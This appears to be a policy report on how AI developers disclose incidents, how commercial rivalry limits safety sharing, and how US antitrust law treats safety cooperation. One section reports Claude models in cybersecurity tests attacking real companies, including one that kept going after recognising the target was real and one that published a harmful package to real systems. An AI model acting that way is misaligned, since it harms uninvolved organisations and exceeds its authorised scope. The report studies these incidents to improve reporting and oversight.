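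But Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, so other developers can't judge how much the wording contributed. Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems in its 29 July report, whereas OpenAI's report was almost all text. OpenAI also set dates for the outside investigation that excluded May and June, so only OpenAI has explained why the early warnings did not reach the right managers.

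### Did other developers check their own systems?

Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its old test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. They stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day they had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

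The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, they did have access. The three models then behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. It continued even after recognising that the company was real.
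- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that this might be a real attack but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considered these incidents mainly operational failures, since its models had not tried to escape. It also thought clearer instructions about what was in scope might have prevented them, which is another reason to want the instructions OpenAI left out.

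OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to search every relevant test run for one particular kind of failure, which is good evidence that one developer's disclosure can improve safety at another. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were part of an incident. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including one of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything.

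The episode is also an argument for early disclosure. The findings OpenAI published on 21 July were only preliminary and included an explanation that investigators later revised, but they were enough for Anthropic to find its own incidents more than a month before the full report came out. Neither company's account mentions a warning through the Frontier Model Forum, so it is unclear whether members also exchanged private information.

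Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Matias and Zhang write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that developers quickly identified earlier incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. In September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six reports under it, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

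Outsiders found some of the later cases. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes two failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce thought the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but was not confident that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Developers' own reviews therefore can't be the only source of information about incidents, especially when nobody can tell whose agent was responsible.

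### Gaps in the reporting rules

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and mutual, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specific event. California and the European Union both require some incident reporting. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined their rules in September. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the Hugging Face attack to show where those rules fall short.

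California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The public found out about the recent incidents from AI companies, the victims, independent researchers and government evaluators.

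GovAI recommends that the rules also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It calls for independent investigations of serious cases, a more reliable way to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which records developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to correct their failures, and somebody would check that they had made the corrections and that the lessons had reached the rest of the industry. GovAI suggests trials of "safe harbours", which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

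The Frontier Model Forum disagrees about near misses, arguing that voluntary channels usually suit them better because broad reporting duties would bury important warnings under trivial ones. Companies might also tell each other less if doing so could oblige them to report to a regulator. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow rules because they would have to obey them, but both concerns are plausible. These concerns are weaker objections to GovAI's point about testing and internal use, since the attack on Hugging Face was a real break-in and still fell below California's threshold.

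Two other proposals would rely on cooperation instead of legal duties. In August an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker Nvidia published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* explains that members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and that no single company would control the findings. One security specialist expected the near misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news.

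At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely. AsiaOne reports that Wong argued businesses and governments using AI also run into serious failures that existing rules do not cover. Developers would benefit from the pilot only if governments passed the lessons on to them.

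### What makes people report in aviation

Wong compared his proposal to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System after a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

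The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can now report a problem to NASA, which removes identifying details and adds reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

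| Feature | American aviation | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | NASA removes identifying details before publication | Forum members share in confidence, but the recipients are competitors |
| Immunity | The regulator waives many penalties for honest mistakes | No comparable general protection, though GovAI proposes trials |
| Neutral recipient | NASA neither regulates airlines nor competes with them | Members' representatives oversee the Forum, and Nvidia's alliance has only a draft plan |
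| Access to lessons | Anyone can search the published reports | Developers decide what to publish |

AI developers could copy parts of aviation's incident reporting system fairly easily, but confidentiality would be harder to achieve. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides that pilot among many thousands, whereas there are so few frontier developers that competitors could probably guess which one had sent an anonymous report about an unusual failure. A system for AI would therefore have to rely more on immunity and a neutral recipient.

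In aviation, individuals can also file reports, whereas the Forum's agreement is between companies. A team at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May, but the managers who responded to the July outage did not know how significant those signs were. If the staff had recognised the danger, a confidential outside channel might have given them another way to raise a warning.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates American aviation accidents whether or not anyone is willing to report them, and it decides what to examine. After the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI chose the outside investigators and the dates they could study.

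## How does commercial rivalry limit what is shared?

Commercial rivalry has led developers to restrict who can use their models and for what, hold back research papers, and make some safety promises depend on what other companies do.

### Access to models

At the start of August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. The two companies had finished testing each other's models a few weeks earlier and had not yet published the results. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of GPT-5's release.

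*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. The terms also forbid reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how to reproduce it). Anthropic's terms for schools contain a nearly identical clause, so this seems to be a standard condition rather than a special rule for OpenAI.

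OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that companies throughout the industry evaluate other AI systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called Anthropic's decision disappointing and pointed out that OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered programming, creative writing and requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

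Both companies' descriptions could be accurate. OpenAI apparently used the same connection to compare how the models responded to suicidal users, which is a safety test, and how well they programmed, which helps a company decide whether its next product can compete. It is unclear from the public evidence whether this broke the contract, which depends on how much the comparisons contributed to building GPT-5.

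Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse took this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. Either way, OpenAI could test Claude only as long as Anthropic permitted it.

Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI reportedly planned to buy Windsurf, a programming tool. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan cited a shortage of computing power, but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase. Windsurf's executives went to Google, and another company took over the rest of the business.

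### Why testing and copying look alike

A safety tester sends a model many requests and records the answers, as does a competitor that wants to copy the model. The developer can see the requests, but not what the other company does with the answers. That company might use them to look for faults, to find out where its own model is weaker, or to train a model through distillation.

Limiting the number of requests would make the model harder to copy, but it would also weaken the test. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 1,000. A tester who runs 100 conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. The tester needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance. Serious faults are often rare, so a useful safety test can produce a lot of text that a competitor could train on.

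More informative access carries a greater commercial risk. A model's full chain of thought is useful to safety testers but is also valuable training material, and a competitor with access to an unreleased model can see what the developer is about to sell. This may be why the agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 would have excluded unreleased models and made each company promise not to keep the other's data, which would have been hard to verify.

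In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The two demands are easier to reconcile if independent evaluators, rather than competitors, do the testing.

### Publication

Google DeepMind's researchers once argued that safety research should be open, and the company has published some of the best-known work in AI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made publishing harder. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company also introduced a six-month embargo for some strategically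 sensitive papers on generative AI.

Much of the withheld work was capability research. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that researchers could not publish papers that would reveal secrets about Gemini, Google's main model, or had to delay them. But researchers also said that the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

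Results of this kind can matter for safety whichever company they embarrass. If Google withholds evidence of a weakness in its own model, customers may trust the model too much, and if the weakness is in OpenAI's model, OpenAI may not know what to fix. A company can have good reasons not to publish a competitor's weakness immediately, but it can still tell the competitor privately. It is unclear from accounts of the Financial Times report whether Google did so. Those accounts also rest on a few people's descriptions of particular decisions, so they can't show how often Google blocked safety research.

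Counts of published papers are a broad but imperfect measure of what companies share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares the generative AI research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six leading American universities, from 2020 to March 2025. A paper with authors from several institutions does not count in full for each. By this measure, OpenAI had 64 papers, with 17,709 citations, and Anthropic had 62.

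In research on safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more than any leading academic institution. A few companies' decisions about what to publish therefore affect much of the work that other researchers build on. The study also found some evidence that companies published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. This fits the reports of stricter rules, but the fall was in AI research in general, and the trend in safety research may have been different.

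*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers only safety papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorts them into 11 approaches. A paper counts if one of the companies published it on its website or if the first author listed one of them as an affiliation.

This rule suits research by a single company better than joint work. The 2025 warning about readable reasoning had lead authors at a government institute and a nonprofit, so the rule would count it for a company only if that company had put it on its website. The two studies also define Google differently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* leaves out Google Brain before it merged with DeepMind in April 2023, whereas *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* combines Google and DeepMind throughout. With the narrower definition, the merger alone could make DeepMind's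 output appear to grow.

Neither method can measure what a company withholds. If a developer publishes 50 safety papers one year and 40 the next, it may have withheld a larger share of its studies, or it may have completed fewer. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how many studies the company had completed, which companies don't normally disclose.

### Methods that also improve the product

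The hardest safety methods to share are those that, like RLHF, also make the product better. Filters that block dangerous requests are another example.

Suppose a developer receives a million requests about biology, of which 100 come from people who want to cause harm. Its filter catches 95 of these but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. A better filter still catches 95 but wrongly blocks only 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000. About 9,000 more legitimate requests then receive an answer, which makes the product more attractive to students and drug companies.

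If a developer explains to a competitor how it made its safety filter less annoying to customers, the competitor's customers benefit just as much. Sharing the design may still make the world safer, since a company whose filter annoys fewer customers has less reason to switch it off. A list of five dangerous requests that got through the filter would help the competitor check its own defences but do little for its sales. Developers therefore have more reason to share the list than the filter design, although the design might prevent more harm.

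Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed more accurate filters for chemical and biological weapons because its safety policy required them, and that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. A competitor can notice a safeguard and build its own version, but it may have to repeat much of the work.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Competition can also affect what a developer promises to do with its own models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. The policy required stricter safeguards for any model that reached certain dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

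On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, identify several other changes. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect models from theft by hostile states, but no longer promises to do so itself. It also no longer promises to show that it has reduced risk to an acceptable level once a model can do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The next threshold for automated research is now much higher, at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons.

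Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. In a remark that Semafor quotes, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

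Anthropic had other reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and some of the strictest security measures may be impossible for a single company. Williams and Freund also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Crossing a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one.

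The old commitment was also weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, allowed it if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

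The new policy has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that meets the new threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that only Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
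| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument for its own | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is when theorists expect competition to be most dangerous. They also don't require one if the competitors are careful but Anthropic can't tell. For example, if Anthropic is 90 per cent sure that each of four competitors has strong safeguards, and these judgements are independent, it can be only 66 per cent sure that all four do, which is hardly strong evidence.

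Secrecy among developers can therefore now leave Anthropic with weaker safeguards. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and must strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If it knows too little about its competitors, it keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas before it would have kept the strict ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and says the promises will work better if other developers are open about what they are doing. A cross-evaluation or a private exchange of safety reports could supply some of that information.

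Williams and Freund first reacted somewhat negatively to the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for the company to be honest than to keep a promise it would not follow in practice, and they value its new reports on overall risk, which also cover some models used only internally. But they worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that a pause would have sent a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Competitors have reason to ask this too, since an agreement between developers is worth little if they expect each other to revise it under pressure.

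Anthropic has since gone further than its written promises appear to require. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). His essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes principles for AI legislation. Public rankings that month put Anthropic and OpenAI close together, so Anthropic did not obviously have a lead that would oblige it to wait, although its unreleased models may have been further ahead.

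The pause in general release is good evidence that a developer can hold back a product without an agreement with its competitors. It is weaker evidence that a developer can stop building more capable models on its own, because the pause does not by itself prevent training or internal use.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects the public, such as withholding the details of jailbreaks. Details of a company's security could also help someone steal a model. Anthropic cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that no company can currently protect a model against the most capable state attackers.

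Secrecy can also encourage investment. A company that expects a safer product to attract customers has a reason to pay for better safeguards, but less of one if competitors receive them immediately. Competition may then spread good practice even if companies don't share their methods. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". However, the companies have copied a kind of document, which is much less demanding than slowing down, and Anthropic's revision of its own policy suggests that the more demanding commitments are more fragile.

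Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes nearly the opposite view of security. In July 2026 he argued that openly available models give defenders more tools, and Axios reports that he persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting such models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run them, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the attack that month, which supports his argument.

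The case for secrecy depends on who would receive the information. A method for making a virus more dangerous should not be public, but if a competitor's model can also explain the method, that competitor needs to know about the problem. Often a developer can warn the competitor without revealing the method. A trade secret is different because competitors are the people the company wants to keep it from.

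Anthropic's policy lets the company remove material from its published risk reports to protect intellectual property, as well as to protect public safety or privacy or to obey the law. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the removals prevent readers from properly assessing the risk. Anthropic's own managers, board or trustees decide whether the removals do that. In a review, the reviewers would see nearly everything and judge whether the removals were reasonable.

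### Hiring, revenue and stock market listings in 2026

Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge to competitors even when companies publish less. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to figures from the research firm Zeki reported in Fortune (2026).

DeepMind had already tried to slow employees' moves to rival developers. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that kept some employees out of the industry for up to a year after they left. Google defended these terms as standard. Companies release new models every few weeks, so much of what a researcher knows about unpublished methods may be out of date after a year. The contracts can also delay safety researchers from taking their expertise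 to another developer.

Competition for staff may also favour openness. Zeki's researchers suggested that DeepMind's stricter publication rules had weakened one of its main attractions for people who care about research. If so, a developer that lets its staff publish could hire better people. But the only evidence is that the departures coincided with the stricter rules, and DeepMind had other troubles at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Google's models had fallen behind the best American ones, and PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relays a report that the company had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers may have left for any of these reasons, or for higher pay.

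Higher revenue has also given developers more to lose by sharing. If a shared method moved 1 per cent of Anthropic's sales to a competitor, the company would lose about 800 million dollars a year, based on its estimated sales in late 2026. This makes caution understandable, although no developer has publicly cited revenue as its reason for withholding a particular safety result.

It is also too early to say how stock market listings will affect cooperation. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief Swedish summary, the Financial Times reported in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned listing, that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The pause in releases followed less than two weeks later. The prospect of a listing evidently did not stop Anthropic from drawing attention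 to its models' risks or delaying new products. But both decisions concerned its own models and did not require it to show a competitor anything.

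## Does competition law allow developers to cooperate on safety?

American antitrust law lets competitors do much safety work together, including most testing and most exchanges of technical warnings. An agreement to delay their models is much riskier and could be illegal even if the companies sincerely want to prevent a disaster. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of cooperation between AI developers.

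### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, which can be implied as well as written. A company can therefore slow development without violating Section 1, even if others do so at the same time, as long as each decides independently.

Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, which means a court condemns them without examining their effects. Felstead explains that courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

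The outcome of a case depends heavily on which standard applies. Under the per se rule, a plaintiff mainly has to prove that the agreement existed. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then explain how it also helped competition, for instance by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

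The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal cases. State attorneys general, private companies and individuals can sue too. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases and can recover three times their losses, so a developer that has reassured the federal government may still be sued by its customers.

### Why safety is not an automatic defence

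The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that could kill people. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

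Brundage and colleagues discussed the case in their 2020 report on trustworthy AI. The case is awkward for AI developers because Askell and colleagues' argument for cooperation, that competition can weaken safety, resembles the engineers' defence. That danger may be a good reason for Congress to regulate, but a company that cited it in court to justify an agreement would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

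Safety can still count in a developer's favour if it makes competition work better. If two companies develop a test together and both sell more reliable models as a result, customers get a better product and can still choose between suppliers, so a court can treat the improvement as a benefit to competition. If the companies instead agree to release fewer models because they would otherwise be careless, the supposed benefit comes from competing less.

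Antitrust specialists disagree about how far judges could stretch this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects short answers from a group of them. One contributor thought that the engineers' case arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The contributor also feared that an exception for safety would lead to exceptions for many other social goals.

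### Testing each other's models

Cross-evaluation is the least legally risky of the main forms of cooperation. Each company learns about faults in its models and remains free to decide what to release, when, and at what price. Felstead thinks cross-evaluation is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns and would probably survive the rule of reason. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic carried especially little antitrust risk because it covered models already on the market and the companies published what they found.

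Tests of unreleased models would be more useful for safety but legally riskier. A tester might work out what a competitor is about to sell and roughly when. Suppose one developer learns that its rival's next model is no better at programming and will not be ready for three months. It could postpone its own release or keep its prices high, which would hurt customers even without an agreement between the companies. The companies could reduce this risk by keeping the testers away from the people who plan products.

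The legal risk also rises if a test result binds the other company. The newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model passes it. A developer that only reports a fault leaves the release decision to its rival, but one that can veto the release has a way to keep a better product off the market.

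### Exchanging incident reports

Cybersecurity offers a useful precedent for sharing warnings about technical failures. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, likens reports of AI incidents and model vulnerabilities to these exchanges when the reports concern specific technical problems.

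The legal risk depends largely on what the reports contain. A developer could explain that its agents escaped from a test environment through a fault in a particular piece of software, and other developers could then look for the same fault. If it added that it had postponed its next model until March, it would give competitors information they do not need for their defences but could use to plan their own releases. Felstead warns that exchanging release dates, prices or product strategies can help companies coordinate even without a formal agreement.

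This makes a permanent exchange somewhat riskier than a single round of tests on public models. In a permanent exchange, staff from competing companies are in regular contact, and an incident often involves an unreleased model or a decision to delay one. The companies can agree in advance on what a report may contain and have a lawyer or a neutral organisation remove the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members may use shared information partly serve the same purpose.

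An exchange can also harm companies that are left out. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of organisations exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure, and they share technical information with each other. *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an April 2026 argument that this arrangement could violate section 1. The argument has not been tested, and there are obvious security reasons to restrict access to a powerful hacking tool. But any such group would be wise to set objective conditions for joining, so that an excluded competitor cannot easily claim that safety was a pretext.

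### Delaying a model together

A joint delay is different because the companies agree to supply less than they otherwise would. Felstead notes that the Supreme Court has called restrictions on output a paradigmatic example of what the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. The table gives his assessment of four versions of coordinated pausing, the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Version | What a developer commits to | Antitrust risk |
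|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, though the public may press it to stop | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with competitors to stop certain work if a model fails its tests | Considerable, and a court may condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all developers use, and a promise to stop if anyone's model fails | Still substantial, but there is an argument for the rule of reason |
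| Legal requirement | Obeying a law or regulation | None, in Felstead's view |

Separate contracts with the auditor do not solve the problem, since a developer whose own model had passed would still stop work because a competitor's had failed. But an independent auditor with objective tests would make it harder for the companies to use a pause for commercial ends, so Felstead sees an argument, though not a strong one, for judging this version by its overall effects.

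The argument relies on an exception for products that could not exist without some agreement between competitors. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the size of the field and the number of players. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court therefore applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, but it struck the limits down. AI developers would have a harder case because they already sell models without a joint pause. They would have to convince a court that a sufficiently safe model is a different product that no company could offer alone.

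In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a suitable rival and start helping it, which raises a related difficulty. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to help. The two would then have an agreement under which one of them leaves the market. Felstead thinks this could violate section 1, depending on the details.

A safer alternative is to share the warning and let each company decide. If developer A tells developer B about a dangerous flaw, B may well stop work on a similar model. The law allows this as long as B has not promised A that it will stop. A court might have trouble telling an independent decision from an agreement, especially if the companies talk often and act within days of each other.

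Some agreements would probably be illegal even if their purpose was good. Felstead gives the example of two leading developers that set a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more safety research. Another is a deal in which one company sells only to businesses and the other only to consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Two developers can divide a research project, with one studying biological threats and the other cyberattacks, but they must not also divide the customers between them.

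### Guidelines, statutes and letters

Many lawful projects may never start because the companies' lawyers are unsure whether the law allows them. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that regulators should explain what kinds of safety cooperation are permissible. Felstead points out that antitrust agencies have limited resources and do not investigate companies merely for working together, but admits that this may not reassure a company when the law is unclear.

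In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse a joint project and set out "safety zones" in which they would normally not challenge one. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

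Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier developers much. If only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division are counted, a project by two of them would leave exactly three others, and a project by three would leave only two. By that count, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in late 2026 would have failed the test, though it might have passed if the agencies had accepted Chinese or smaller American developers as substitutes.

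In February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. The comment period closed in May, but according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, they had issued nothing by the summer. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had criticised the withdrawal for leaving "millions of businesses in the dark". One research group proposed a safety zone for joint research by companies with a combined market share of up to 25 per cent, a limit that might still exclude the leaders.

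The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research ventures by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times that amount. In some cases, the winning side can recover lawyers' fees.

The Act's definition of research includes experiments, model testing and the exchange of research results. Joint red teaming or a common benchmark for robustness would therefore probably qualify if the companies have a contract. The Act does not protect agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a partner's own products, divide up markets, or exchange price and sales information that the research does not require, so it probably would not protect a joint delay. Felstead suggests that Congress could add a narrow exception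 for pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a set time and are open to review.

A developer can also describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable letter reflects only the department's present intentions, and it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. When Felstead wrote in 2025, no frontier developer seemed to have asked for one. He suggests that companies may fear drawing the department's attention to a project and getting only a non-committal answer.

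Legislation could give stronger protection. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress exempted certain exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance related to the risks of frontier models, and Felstead thinks it has considerable merit. The draft would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

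Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower bill. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that the bill would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data from American ones. By September 2026 the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The descriptions mention only information sharing, so the proposal would do little for companies that wanted to slow AI development together.

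A 2023 European Union regulation exempts many joint research agreements from the EU's competition rules, and companies do not have to apply for permission. Partners that compete with each other generally need a combined market share of 25 per cent or less to qualify, and an agreement that limits output or sales usually loses the exemption. Competitors with a larger share can still do research together, but they have to assess for themselves whether their agreement is lawful. European law distinguishes research from joint decisions about products in much the same way as American law and the economic model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin.

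### Do developers need a waiver?

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the government did not have to take part in talks between developers but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied two days later that his company welcomed a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He said the three companies did not need a waiver for this and compared their work to cooperation between airlines.

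Amodei and OpenAI may have been talking about different things. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, understood Amodei's waiver to cover discussions of joint limits on the pace of development. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's talks seemed to concern safety cooperation in general, not an agreement to slow down or stop. Both companies could be right, since they can exchange technical warnings under existing law but would take a serious risk by negotiating a slower schedule.

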